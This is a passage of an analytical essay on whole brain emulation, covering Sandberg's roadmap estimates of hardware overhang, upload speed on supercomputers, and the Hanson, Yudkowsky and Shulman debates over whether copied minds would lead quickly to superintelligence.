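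Neuroscience has advanced too, but researchers still can't do the hardest part, which is inferring what a neuron does from its structure. They can record about a hundred times as much neural data as in 2008, but nobody has recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the technical problem into scanning a brain and turning the scan into a working model, and doesn't list computing as a separate part.

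All this puts the probability that neuroscience comes last above Sandberg's 35%, unless emulations need much more detail than a network of simple spiking neurons.

### Which technology comes last

If computing is the last of the required technologies to arrive, the scanners and brain models will have been ready for years and researchers will probably have emulated smaller animals, so the world will have plenty of warning. The first human upload will cost between $1 million and $1 billion to run at human speed. A team could have an upload sooner by running it more slowly, an option Sandberg mentions but doesn't model. Uploads will then speed up gradually. If computing gets ten times cheaper every four to six years, as it did for decades before 2008, the cost of a billion-dollar upload will take 12 to 18 years to fall to $1 million, which Sandberg considers roughly the price at which uploads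 can compete with human workers.

If scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, computers that can run uploads already exist by then. Sandberg measures this hardware overhang by the number of uploads that $1 million can run on the day uploading first works. When computing comes last, the number is between 0.001 and 1. When another requirement comes last, the distribution is densest below 1,000, but the number is at least several billion in a quarter of cases and at least 10¹⁶ in a tenth.

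Even with the modest overhang of 1,000, a company with $1 billion to spend could run a million uploads, or 10,000 at 100 times human speed, and get a million years of work in the first calendar year. With no overhang, the same money might run a single upload for one year of work. There might also be little warning. Sandberg points out that a breakthrough in neuroscience could come after decades in which most people had given up on the field. After a breakthrough in scanning, a great many uploads could be copied from only a few scanned brains.

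An overhang in the billions is much less believable, and Sandberg himself is unsure how seriously to take it. It arises when the brain turns out to be simple and the breakthrough comes after computing has become almost free. At the top of his 90% range for 2100, one dollar buys 3 × 10⁵² instructions a second. He also cites a physical estimate that a kilogram of matter, with single atoms as bits, could perform up to 10⁴⁰ operations a second. A dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of such computers. An overhang of a thousand, or even a million, doesn't depend on such extreme assumptions.

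### One machine at two levels of detail

LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, took first place in the June 2026 ranking by TOP500 (2026) at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It was still first in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The speed of an upload on this machine would be

speed relative to a human = operations available ÷ operations needed at human speed

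The roadmap estimates that a spiking network, which tracks each neuron's firing and each synapse's state, needs 10¹⁸ operations a second. Dividing the machine's speed by this figure gives 2.2, so the first upload would think about twice as fast as a person. (The roadmap's own multiplication yields 10¹⁹, which would mean about a fifth of human speed.) Electrophysiology, which also tracks the currents inside each cell, needs 10²² operations a second, so an upload on the same machine would run about 4,550 times slower than a person. An hour of thought would take about six months, which is too slow for conversation.

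Running that second upload at human speed would take about 4,550 LineShines. Each uses 42.22 megawatts, so together they would use about 190 gigawatts. Sandberg found that most of his scenarios needed far more energy than a living brain uses, and some needed more than the world's electricity production, but he left energy costs out of the model.

According to ITPro, Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centres together have the computing power of 15.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, for a total of about 1.6 × 10²². In theory, they could jointly run one electrophysiological upload at slightly above human speed, if low precision were good enough and the sites could somehow work as one machine.

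### Why computing power is not the same as speed

LineShine's headline speed comes from HPL, a benchmark that suits supercomputers unusually well. The processors solve a huge system of equations and spend most of their time calculating. A second, harder benchmark, HPCG, makes them fetch scattered data from memory and exchange results much more often. LineShine leads TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) ranking with 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 1% of its headline speed. The American machine El Capitan, in second place, runs at about 1% of its own headline speed.

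| Benchmark | Speed as a spiking network | Speed with electrophysiology |
|---|---|---|
| HPL (headline) | 2.2 times human speed | 1/4,550 |
| HPCG | 1/45 | 1/455,000 |

Nobody knows which benchmark an emulated brain would resemble more. A neuron sends each spike to thousands of synapses, many of them far away, and that pattern looks more like the second benchmark. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise say that memory capacity and the connections between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw processing does.

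AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* instead derives the brain's computing performance from an estimate of how many messages its parts exchange each second. If brains had the same ratio of calculation to communication as computers, a brain would perform between 0.9 × 10¹⁶ and 33.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, well below the roadmap's figure for a spiking network. However, AI Impacts did not investigate whether the ratios are similar, and a computer may need many operations to imitate one brain operation.

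Speeding up a single mind is also harder than running more minds. The roadmap's electrophysiological model updates the brain 10,000 times a second, and each update needs the results of the one before. Extra processors can share the work of one update, but they can't start the next one early. At human speed, each update must finish within 100 microseconds. At 1,000 times human speed, it must finish within 100 nanoseconds, during which light travels 30 metres, and messages between processors are slower than light. Engineers could ease the problem by putting neighbouring parts of the brain on neighbouring chips, because signals between distant regions take several milliseconds even in a living brain and don't have to arrive within a single update. Separate uploads don't need to exchange anything. An overhang of 1,000 would therefore certainly be enough to run 1,000 uploads at human speed, but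 it might not be enough to run one upload 1,000 times faster.

There should still be room for a large speed-up. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) cites a neuroscience rule that anything a person does in a second takes at most about 100 sequential steps, because neurons fire only about 100 times a second. The brain gets so much done because billions of neurons work at once. An ordinary processor in 2013 could carry out over a billion sequential steps a second, but Yudkowsky notes that sequential speed had hardly risen since 2004. Manufacturers have mostly increased computing power by adding processors, and LineShine has nearly 14 million cores. More processors are ideal for running many uploads but less helpful for making a single upload faster.

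### Does a faster mind become a superintelligence?

Chalmers distinguishes the speed explosion, in which researchers run on the computers they improve, from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other, but they would work well together. His example is a machine that, in two subjective years, produces a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, which take slightly less than four calendar years, the latest machine is 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent as the original. Without the gains in speed, it would take 20 years to reach the same intelligence.

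In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, Hutter asks whether anyone would notice an explosion. Suppose uploads live in a simulated world, and someone speeds up the uploads and that world together. The uploads would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. Outsiders would see the simulated world speed up until they could no longer follow it. Hutter concludes that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

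Speeding up only the mind has a different effect, because the mind has longer to think between events. Hutter expects its decisions to improve, judged by the outside world's clock, up to some limit on what anyone can do with the same information. For example, a chess player who gets an hour for each of her opponent's minutes will usually play better, though she has learned no more about chess. But a faster mind also receives less new information per hour of its own thinking. If the world speeds up instead, the mind is better informed but has less time to reason. So Hutter thinks it is hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence, whereas Chalmers stipulates that speed is not intelligence.

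Extra time helps a mind only if it can keep improving. Hutter observes that some algorithms improve the longer they run, while many learning algorithms reach a plateau. Human minds may well have plateaus too. Yudkowsky supposes that some people could never understand linear algebra, however long they tried. If such a person were immortal and never bored, he could in principle simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. The simulation would do linear algebra, but the person still wouldn't understand it. A sped-up upload could be limited in much the same way. It might build a mind more capable than its own, but that would be redesign rather than an effect of speed alone.

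Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to learn, and players who have learned it can get faster but not better. He and a colleague earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, on a scale from zero to one, and their theory includes a best possible agent. If humans were already close to it, uploads could improve only by getting faster or better informed, and anyone who watched a recording of them in slow motion could follow what they were doing. Hutter doubts that humans are that close but can't rule it out. He points out that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and he sees no good reason for the scale to stop at people.

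He is probably right about that. If so, speed-up alone would be enough for superintelligence in Bostrom's broader sense but not in Chalmers's.

### What speed is worth, and what has to wait

Yudkowsky treats time as a resource, valuable because some events can happen only after others. Nobody could have invented jet planes before engines, however many people had worked on them. He thinks science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, which would make speeding up an upload worth more than copying it. One of his examples is Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against the world. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and Kasparov won after four months. The example is weak because Kasparov could read his opponents' discussions, as Yudkowsky later acknowledged. The crowd also struggled partly because people can't copy skills or half-finished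 thoughts from one head to another, though uploads might be able to.

Fields differ in how much their research has to wait for the physical world. High-energy physicists wait for particle accelerators, and Yudkowsky writes that if astronomers thought twice as fast, they would be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Mathematicians wait for almost nothing. Yudkowsky argues that most research is closer to mathematics than one might expect, because most laboratories close overnight. If instruments limited their work, laboratories would run them around the clock, as observatories do.

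A simple formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, gives the size of the effect. If a fraction w of a project's calendar time goes on waiting for the outside world, and the researchers speed up their thinking by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If a project at human speed involves waiting for a fifth of the time, uploads running at 100 times human speed would finish it 4.8 times as fast, and uploads running at a million times human speed would finish it five times as fast. The uploads would spend almost all of their subjective time waiting.

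Yudkowsky replies that they would work on faster instruments and extract more from existing data rather than just wait, as a whole civilisation would if it were shut in a box with a slow internet connection. In his example, a machine intelligence that can predict how proteins fold orders custom proteins by email and uses them to build much faster tools. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since made protein structures far easier to predict, but no one has built molecular machinery of that kind, so prediction was evidently not the only missing step. Yudkowsky concedes that new instruments take time to build, but he expects the total delay to look short from outside.

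Redesigning an upload is the project that matters most for the interval, and it may involve unusually little waiting. Uploads could test a change to their memory on a fellow upload, inside the computer. Watching the result for a subjective year would take less than four days at 100 times human speed. If only 1% of the work is tied to calendar time, the formula gives a speed-up of about 50. Uploads would still need to study living brains to answer some questions, particularly if the original scan had missed something.

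Once the uploads had used up the overhang, they would need better software or new chips to run any faster, and new chips come from factories that people build at ordinary human speed. Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky no longer expects faster hardware to drive an intelligence explosion, though he argued at seventeen that it would. He expects more from better algorithms, which for an upload would mean redesigning the mind.

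## Hanson's economy of uploads that remain close to human

In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson works out what would follow if people could copy a mind onto a computer but not redesign it. They could run a person faster or make a million copies of her, but her motives and abilities would stay the same. Hanson argues that this would be enough to drive most people out of work and bring wages down close to the cost of running a computer.

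In an online debate (Hanson and Hughes 2006), the bioethicist James Hughes took Hanson to be claiming that uploads would outcompete humans because they were more capable. Hanson replied that his main argument was that uploads would cost much less. If he is right, uploads could transform the world long before anyone makes one of them more intelligent.

### One lawyer who accepts copying

Hanson starts with a single upload, a contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her spouse, her job and her paintings, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks the lawyer might well agree if she expects the copy to find life worth living, which depends largely on whether the copy can earn enough for some minimum standard of living.

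Suppose, to use invented figures, that contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year, that running an upload costs $10,000 a year, and that this lawyer would rather exist than not on any income above $12,000. The first copy is then worth making. The copy could borrow the price of her hardware and repay it from her wages, so nobody needs savings to create her. The same reasoning applies to the thousandth copy.

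But as the copies draft more contracts, the price of a contract falls. By the time wages fall to $60,000, many human lawyers have left for other work. The copying continues until wages reach $12,000. If another upload is just as good at contracts and would accept $10,500, her copies take over and wages fall to that level, $500 above the cost of running an upload.

There are now more contract lawyers than ever, and a large fraction are copies of one woman. Most uploads may have refused to copy themselves on these terms, but that makes no difference if enough others are willing and can't agree among themselves to keep wages up. This can also happen in trades that no upload has learned yet. An investor lends one upload the cost of her training and recovers it from the wages of her copies, much as a software company recovers the cost of writing a program.

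Speed doesn't change the result, because Hanson counts wages per piece of work. An upload running at ten times human speed costs about ten times as much and drafts ten times as many contracts.

Hanson expects some delay before uploads replace human workers. Early uploads would have crude bodies or none, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. People learn most jobs by watching their colleagues, and early uploads' colleagues would mostly be humans working at human speed. A large group of copies of one person might also think too much alike to do well in creative trades.

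The price of running an upload could cause a much longer delay. At the initial hourly cost projected in the 2026 memo on brain emulation, no upload could undercut a human lawyer. Wages would fall slowly as computers got cheaper, or almost at once if uploading arrived with a large hardware overhang.

Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), gives a looser estimate of how far wages would fall. ("Em" is his word for an upload, short for brain emulation.) Once firms have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs, and have 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. The invented lawyer could then earn up to $40,000.

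Hughes wanted governments to slow such a transition and guarantee everyone an income. Hanson replied that redistribution would not keep wages up. Only population controls far stricter than China's could do that, by preventing the vast majority of uploads from existing. He called this a forecast, not a recommendation. Governments would have to enforce the limit everywhere, since a single country that allowed copying could supply cheap labour to the rest.

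### How values can change when nobody edits a mind

As wages fall, people willing to work for low wages make up a growing share of the population. Suppose ten people upload. Nine want long holidays and refuse to make copies who would have to live on subsistence pay. The tenth loves her work and makes 990 copies of herself. The share of the population devoted to work has risen from 10% to 99% without anyone changing their mind.

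Hanson compares this to Darwinian evolution, as distinct from value drift within a single mind, but it would be much faster than biological evolution. Human parents need about twenty years to raise a child, who may not share their values. Factories could make hardware for new uploads in far less time, and a copy starts with exactly the values of her original. Investors would speed up the process further by lending to capable people with extreme and adaptable values, who are the most likely to repay.

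Hanson expects selection over many rounds of copying to favour uploads whose choices bring their line of copies the highest long-term return. Uploads reluctant to copy themselves would own a shrinking share of the world's wealth, while those who copy themselves just for company would multiply for a while and then run out of money. Uploads would still take leisure to the extent that it makes them productive.

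Attitudes to death would change too. Suppose an upload could make a copy of herself for a risky venture that will probably fail, leaving the copy unable to pay for her hardware. Some people would see this as sending someone to her death. Others would see it as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. Hanson expects this second group to prosper because they would take more worthwhile risks.

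Selection of this kind can fill the world with copies of the ablest person anyone has scanned, which would raise average ability a great deal. It is not enhancement, because it can't by itself produce someone abler than that person. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive families of copies, and compares their members to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Enough of these people working together might count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, even if every member were within the human range. To go beyond that range, someone would have to add new variation, as in Carl Shulman's later proposal to breed uploads for ability.

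Hanson did foresee cruder methods that would amount to deliberate editing. In the 1994 essay he writes that someone would probably try the equivalent of drugs or even torture on uploads, restarting from the same saved copy until something worked. He does not advocate this, and he suspects that people already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

Selection alone might make uploads seem less than human. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), expects firms to choose robot-like people to emulate, which would leave little practical difference between uploads and other AI. Hanson partly disagrees. He thinks successful uploads would more often be married, religious and agreeable, because productive people today are. Both predictions are about which human personalities would succeed, and neither involves an ability that no human has had.

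### A limited set of adjustments

In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a conference talk given four years before the book, Hanson (2012) described an early upload as a "big opaque black box". Its owners could choose whether to run it, but they could not take out the part that understands music or merge two copies who had lived apart. When an audience member asked about minds merging, he replied that something like it would probably happen eventually, and that he had chosen to study the period before it did.

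*The Age of Em* allows for slightly more. Hanson writes that people still understand brains too poorly to usefully reorganise an upload beyond "a limited set of tweaks". In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander compares the people making these tweaks to someone who doesn't know how to write a web page but can work out by trial and error how to change its background colour. He writes that many of the tweaks would resemble psychiatric drugs but could be stronger, because an upload has no body to suffer side effects and an engineer could apply them to one small region of the brain.

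One of the book's examples is an adjustment that suppresses sexual desire, perhaps with a switch that the upload controls. Hanson also thinks uploads might lose some of their interest in art or parenting, and might enlarge or shrink particular brain regions. Resizing brain regions comes closest to redesign. But he thinks uploads are unlikely to lose any major human capacity altogether, because the parts of a mind depend on one another in complicated ways.

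Alexander thinks even these adjustments could change workers greatly. Employers could keep every worker constantly on a simulated stimulant, or control the reward centres of their brains, until the workers neither had nor wanted thoughts about anything but the task. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that such workers would be less productive than Alexander supposes. He argues that breaks make people work better, and don't seem to do so mainly by motivating them. People whose minds wander notice problems they weren't asked to look for, and love and sex help people form useful relationships. Since evolution kept these habits because they were useful, he thinks it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to remove them.

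This is the more persuasive half of his case against easy improvement. An adjustment that helps with one task can do damage elsewhere that may not appear for years. But much depends on whether the gains from small adjustments compound. If each of Hanson's 1,000 adjustments made an upload 1% more productive, and the gains compounded, she would be about 21,000 times as productive. At 0.1% each, she would be about 2.7 times as productive. Drugs rarely combine this well. Hanson also expects that after an early burst of experiments, new adjustments would arrive slowly and perhaps add little.

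### A year or two, or a thousand

Hanson bases his estimate of how long the period would last partly on history. He counts three eras so far (foraging, farming and industry) and observes that economies grew faster in each than in the one before. Extrapolating from this small sample, he estimates that an upload economy would double in less than a month and that its era would last a year or two.

Hanson also has an economic reason to expect fast growth. A modern factory can make machines worth as much as its own in about one to three months, but the world economy takes about fifteen years to double because factories can't make the people who work with the machines. If uploads did this work, factories could make the workers as well as the machines.

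Hanson expects uploads typically to run at about 1,000 times human speed, so one or two calendar years would be one or two thousand subjective years for them. On Overcoming Bias, he reaches a similar figure with a different calculation. He supposes that AI, at past rates of progress, would need another three centuries to match humans, during which the economy would double twenty times. If uploads arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, and an economy that doubles every month would complete them in ten months. He expects uploads to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling, so they would experience at least ten subjective centuries in those ten months.

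Hanson thinks that minds grow inflexible with experience, and that uploads would stop being competitive within a few subjective centuries. Younger copies would replace them, and each would have to learn what its predecessors had found out. A thousand years of research would therefore be done by many uploads in succession, as it has been by humans.

In the 1994 essay, Hanson names two developments that would end the period. Someone might build human-level AI that runs on comparably cheap hardware, or people might learn enough about the brain's large-scale organisation to change it substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of a mind. According to Alexander's summary of the later book, a catastrophe could also end the period. If AI ended it, uploads might still be at human level at that point.

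Hanson keeps uploading and redesign well apart, but someone with a biological brain might hardly notice the gap. She could read about the first upload one spring and about something far beyond human intelligence the next. In that year, an upload running at 1,000 times her speed would have experienced about 1,000 years.

### Whether uploads would soon learn to improve themselves

Many of Hanson's critics think redesign would arrive much sooner. Alexander points out that brain research is held back today because opening someone's brain is dangerous and governments forbid most experiments on it. Uploading would remove the danger, and he thinks it would remove the bans too. Researchers could run a randomised trial on thousands of identical copies and reload any that died. At 1,000 times human speed, they could run a hundred ten-year trials one after another in a calendar year.

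They would also have a strong commercial reason to try. One reader of Hanson's reply to Alexander commented that if an upload did the same work with 10% less processing, she and her copies could take over an industry, and the researchers who produced her could live off the licence fees. This follows from Hanson's own wage argument, since a small saving on hardware is decisive once hardware is nearly the whole cost of a worker. A cheaper upload would not necessarily be more intelligent, but the profits could pay for research into both lower costs and greater intelligence.

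Rafal Smigrodzki argued on a mailing list in 2016 that brains are easier to understand than Hanson supposes because they are modular. A brain-machine interface with a few hundred electrodes and some software can already bypass the cerebellum and the spinal cord and move a limb. Smigrodzki also argued that a brain builds most of its detailed structure by applying a few general principles to experience. Researchers who learned those principles could build a generic human mind without understanding every detail of any particular person.

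Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, replied by comparing brains to old software. Suppose someone has dozens of old financial programs, each a tangle of improvised code, and has only the machine instructions, not the readable text the programmers wrote. Extracting a general financial system from them would be very hard, and it would be no easier with programs that learn from data. Even when programmers can read old software, they have only limited success in rejuvenating it. Hanson added that one successful interface doesn't show that brains are more modular than software, and that nobody knows whether brains run on only a few principles or also need masses of other detail.

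Based on this comparison, he thinks changing a brain without understanding it will mostly do harm. When a system's parts depend on one another in unknown ways, far more changes will damage it than improve it. Brains tolerate damage better than programs do, though tolerating a change doesn't mean benefiting from it. Some people function well after surgeons have removed half of their brain, while a single wrong instruction can crash a computer.

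Trial and error can also find useful changes that nobody understands. Psychiatrists prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, and they had no identical copies of a patient to test it on. But lithium treats an illness, and no drug has yet turned an average mathematician into a great one. This suggests that crude changes are better at correcting faults than at adding abilities.

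On Overcoming Bias, Hanson has also answered a version of the objection that concerns AI research. His critics imagine a million uploads working on AI, each a million times as fast as a human and a hundred times as good as the average researcher. These uploads would do a hundred billion times as much research as the thousand or so average researchers of the past, and would make three centuries of progress in a tenth of a second.

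He gives several reasons why this could not happen. A million uploads at that speed would cost as much as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously first. Researchers who have published a hundred times as much as their colleagues would not reliably do so again in a new field. Where economists have measured it, progress seems to grow roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. Most useful innovation comes from outside formal research, and advances in one field depend on advances in others.

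Even after taking the square root, progress would be much faster than Hanson's timetable allows. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, which would compress three centuries into about eight hours. Without the hundredfold advantage in quality, and with a team a thousand times smaller, the same rule still gives less than four months. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends mostly on his claim that AI could not advance far ahead of everything else. That may be true of new chips or factory methods, which take physical work, but it's harder to believe of research that consists mainly of thought and code.

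Hanson also doubts that inspecting uploads would even double the speed of AI research relative to other fields. If it did, at least five doublings of the economy and five subjective centuries would remain. His estimate is a guess, though it follows naturally from his comparison with unreadable code.

Hanson makes a good case that the people who build the first upload won't know how to improve it. It is less clear why a civilisation of exceptionally able uploads who can freely experiment on copies of themselves should need a thousand subjective years to learn how. But much of this dispute concerns subjective time. If uploads running at 1,000 times human speed needed only thirty subjective years to find a way to superintelligence, they would find it in eleven calendar days instead of about a year.

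### Whether uploads will come first

Hanson's scenario also depends on uploads arriving before human-level AI. When he wrote *The Age of Em*, his main evidence came from informally asking experienced AI researchers how far their own field had come toward human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total, while he thought uploads might be ready within about a century.

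Alexander thought the comparison unfair. Surveys of AI researchers had predicted human-level AI in less than fifty years, but Hanson set them aside in favour of his own informal conversations. For his estimate of when uploading would be possible, Hanson relied on a few enthusiastic futurists and didn't ask neuroscientists a similar question. Alexander added that engineers usually build something new before they can copy biology. For example, cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings.

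AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* makes the related argument that researchers would have to model a brain's components before they could copy it exactly, and that what they learned would probably help someone build brain-inspired AI first. This argument is stronger the more researchers would have to learn, so it is weakest if Hanson is right that they would need to understand only cells and synapses.

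According to AISafety.info, Hanson still expected in 2024, after the arrival of large language models, that uploads would come before other forms of cheap AGI. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gives roughly 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and is "pretty sure" that it won't come within thirty years. He recalls leaving graduate school for Silicon Valley in 1983 because new demonstrations had convinced him that such AI was near, and says that similarly impressive demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He would start to worry about AI displacing people once it earned a large share of what the world pays for work, and that share was still very low.

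Even so, he now calls emulation only "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. This is a much weaker claim than his earlier one, that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrived. In Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he expects the world's population to peak in about thirty years and then shrink. He expects innovation to stop as a result, perhaps for centuries, unless cheap human-level AI arrives in time. Such a pause would presumably stop work on brain scanning too, so it gives uploads no advantage.

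Few experts now seem to share the order Hanson expected, judging by Caviola and Saad's survey and the 2026 memo. His old estimate treated AI as a collection of slowly advancing subfields, but language models brought rapid progress in many of them at once.

If AI does come first, part of Hanson's economic analysis would still apply. In the 2012 talk, he distinguished the effects of any machine worker that factories can copy from the effects that occur only if the worker is an emulated human. Falling wages and very fast growth don't require emulated humans. But AI workers would take the jobs that uploads fill in his scenario, so nobody would have a commercial reason to make a million copies of the contract lawyer.

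## Shulman's path from copied workers to superintelligence

Hanson expects uploads to stay roughly human for a thousand subjective years or more. Carl Shulman also starts with a faithful copy of a person that nobody knows how to redesign. But he argues that the makers of the first affordable uploads would put copies of them to work on improving uploads, and that superintelligence could follow very soon in calendar time.

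The two men argued about this in November 2008, during a longer blog debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether AI could improve itself very quickly ("foom"). Shulman and James Miller wrote guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the exchange.

### Hanson's race to build the first upload

Early in the debate, Hanson asked why the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had not taken over the world. Engelbart's team built computer tools to help it build better ones, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, so a small team can foresee the future clearly and still not get far ahead.

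His post *Emulations Go Foom* applies this reasoning to uploads. He expects dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. In his scenario, most fail within a decade, but one eventually produces an upload that is clearly sane and cooperative. That group's closest rival is probably no more than about a year behind.

The leading project then has to make its upload cheaper, so its engineers simplify the emulation, checking each time that the upload stays sane. Hanson expects them to find savings of several orders of magnitude easily, but further savings to be hard. The project starts selling uploads once they cost much less than human workers, though regulators and customers may take months or years to accept them. Some groups later try larger reorganisations of uploaded minds. Hanson expects this to be very hard, based on his own experience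 in AI research, but allows that such a rich society might manage it.

### Copying the engineers

Shulman replied the same day in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that if an upload costs less to run than a skilled worker earns, it also costs less than the engineers improving it. The project can therefore copy its own best engineer instead of hiring. The upload can learn a new field quickly, and every copy made afterwards will know it too. With experts no longer scarce, only the supply of hardware limits the research.

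Shulman describes the result with an equation. Let s be the stock of knowledge, counted in researcher-years already spent on improving uploads. Let h be the project's hardware, and let e be the number of uploaded researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then h × e researchers are at work, and the stock grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Efficiency e depends on s because the researchers keep finding ways to run uploads with less computing power. As knowledge grows, the same machines can run more researchers, who then add knowledge faster.

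How fast this goes depends on how much the research improves efficiency, which Shulman leaves open. As an invented example, suppose 5,000 people have worked for ten years, a total of 50,000 researcher-years, and the project's hardware can run a million uploads at human speed. The table shows how long it would take before the same hardware could run a thousand times as many.

| Each doubling of the stock of research multiplies efficiency by | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time with ten times the hardware |
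|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 100 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 4 months | 13 days |
| 4 | 18 days | 2 days |

Ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner, but it can't turn diminishing returns into an explosion. Shulman overstates the effect of hardware when he writes that steady doubling of efficiency would need a different relation between knowledge and efficiency for each amount of hardware. In the second row, efficiency doubles steadily with any amount of hardware, and only the doubling time changes. A threshold does appear if human engineers still do most of the research while hardware is scarce, because more efficient uploads then add little to the total research.

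Even in the first row, machines that initially ran one million researchers would run 11 million after one year. But the equation only gives the number of researchers. A thousandfold gain would produce a billion researchers no more capable than the first million, and they would still have to discover how to improve a mind to make a more capable one.

Shulman's calculation also begins only when an upload becomes cheaper than an engineer, and the first working upload may be far more expensive. In *Billion Dollar Bots*, Miller imagines a group that spends $300 million to rent roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours. Its upload thinks at a tenth of human speed. Everyone can then see what is coming, and governments may spend trillions on the race, but the upload is useless as a worker. On Sandberg's figures, this stage could last more than a decade, though a large hardware overhang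 would remove it.

### Who gets the benefit

Shulman expects a government to give the project a large share of the country's server farms, or to seize the technology if a private firm has it. A firm that avoided notice could sell music, books and games made by its fast uploads, or make private deals with a few billionaires.

Hanson replied that this was "a basic economic confusion". A firm that uses its own uploads gives up the rent that others would pay for them, so they are no cheaper for it than for anyone else. Shulman answered that as long as the firm alone knew how to make cheap uploads, its money would buy much more research than its rivals' would, and that selling the technology early would risk losing the secret. Miller pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman agreed, provided that lenders could count on courts to enforce their contracts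 afterwards.

This part of the dispute affects who ends up with power more than it affects the length of the interval. If Hanson is right, the firm rents out its uploaded engineers, and many firms use them to improve uploads. The total amount of research would be smaller only if owners used more of the hardware for other work, such as drafting contracts.

### Yudkowsky's doubts about uploads

Yudkowsky wrote that Shulman had "said much of what needed saying", but he did not think uploads were a good way to reach superintelligence. He classed uploads as modified humans, who might resent exploitation or slowly go insane, and whose brains would be difficult to modify without superhuman intelligence. He thought Hanson's scenario on its own was "just more of the same but faster".

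He also thought it contradictory, arguing that anyone who could make an upload a thousand times cheaper without driving it insane would know enough to upgrade it. Hanson answered that the first uploads would probably include far more detail than they needed, as the Oxford roadmap also expected, so engineers could cut costs a great deal by leaving some out.

This answer works well for the first savings but less well for later ones. Once engineers have removed the unnecessary detail, the obvious way to save more is to carry out the brain's computations more efficiently, which requires knowing what those computations are. Making uploads cheaper would then require much the same knowledge as making them smarter. So the further Hanson's cost-cutting goes, the less plausible it is that engineers still can't redesign uploads.

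### Copying and speeding up the ablest researchers

Researchers on a human project vary widely in ability, but a project staffed by uploads can raise everyone to the level of its best researcher. In the debate, Shulman imagines a workforce equivalent to tens or hundreds of millions of Einsteins and von Neumanns. The forum post *Modest Superintelligences* (2012) goes further and proposes ten billion uploads of von Neumann, each running at ten times human speed, which together would do 100 billion years of his work every calendar year. The post counts such a group as superintelligent, although creating it would not require improving any mind.

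The copies could study different subjects before copying themselves again, but they would still approach each subject as the same man.

In a smaller illustrative example, a thousand copies of a good researcher each run at 100 times human speed. Together they do 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 researcher-years of work in a calendar year, twice the total effort of the invented human project above.

The calculation assumes enough hardware to run 100,000 uploads at human speed. It also assumes that the copies can divide the work without repeating one another, stay sane through a century of experience per calendar year, and never have to wait for the outside world. It measures effort in researcher-years but doesn't estimate how many the problem needs.

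Shulman uses much more extreme figures in the debate. He asks Hanson to imagine someone who could study for a hundred years in eight hours and then split into a million copies, each a thousand times as fast as a human. He then asks whether they would really be unable to write a superhuman AI in a month. Studying that fast would require a speed-up of about 110,000 times, and the copies would do more than 80 million researcher-years of work in the month.

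If the uploads succeeded, they would have written a new superintelligent machine but would still be human in ability themselves. Superintelligence would have come a month after uploading without anyone enhancing an upload. That is a very different outcome for someone who hoped to become superintelligent by uploading, though the difference might matter little to the rest of the world.

### Varying the copies and keeping what works

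*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010), a later paper, suggests a way to improve the uploads themselves. Experimenters would give thousands or millions of copies of one upload different kinds of education and test them all. They would use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest to free their hardware. They could also alter the software to imitate drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive.

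The selection in Hanson's economy only spreads abilities that people already have, while Shulman's experimenters create new differences and select among those.

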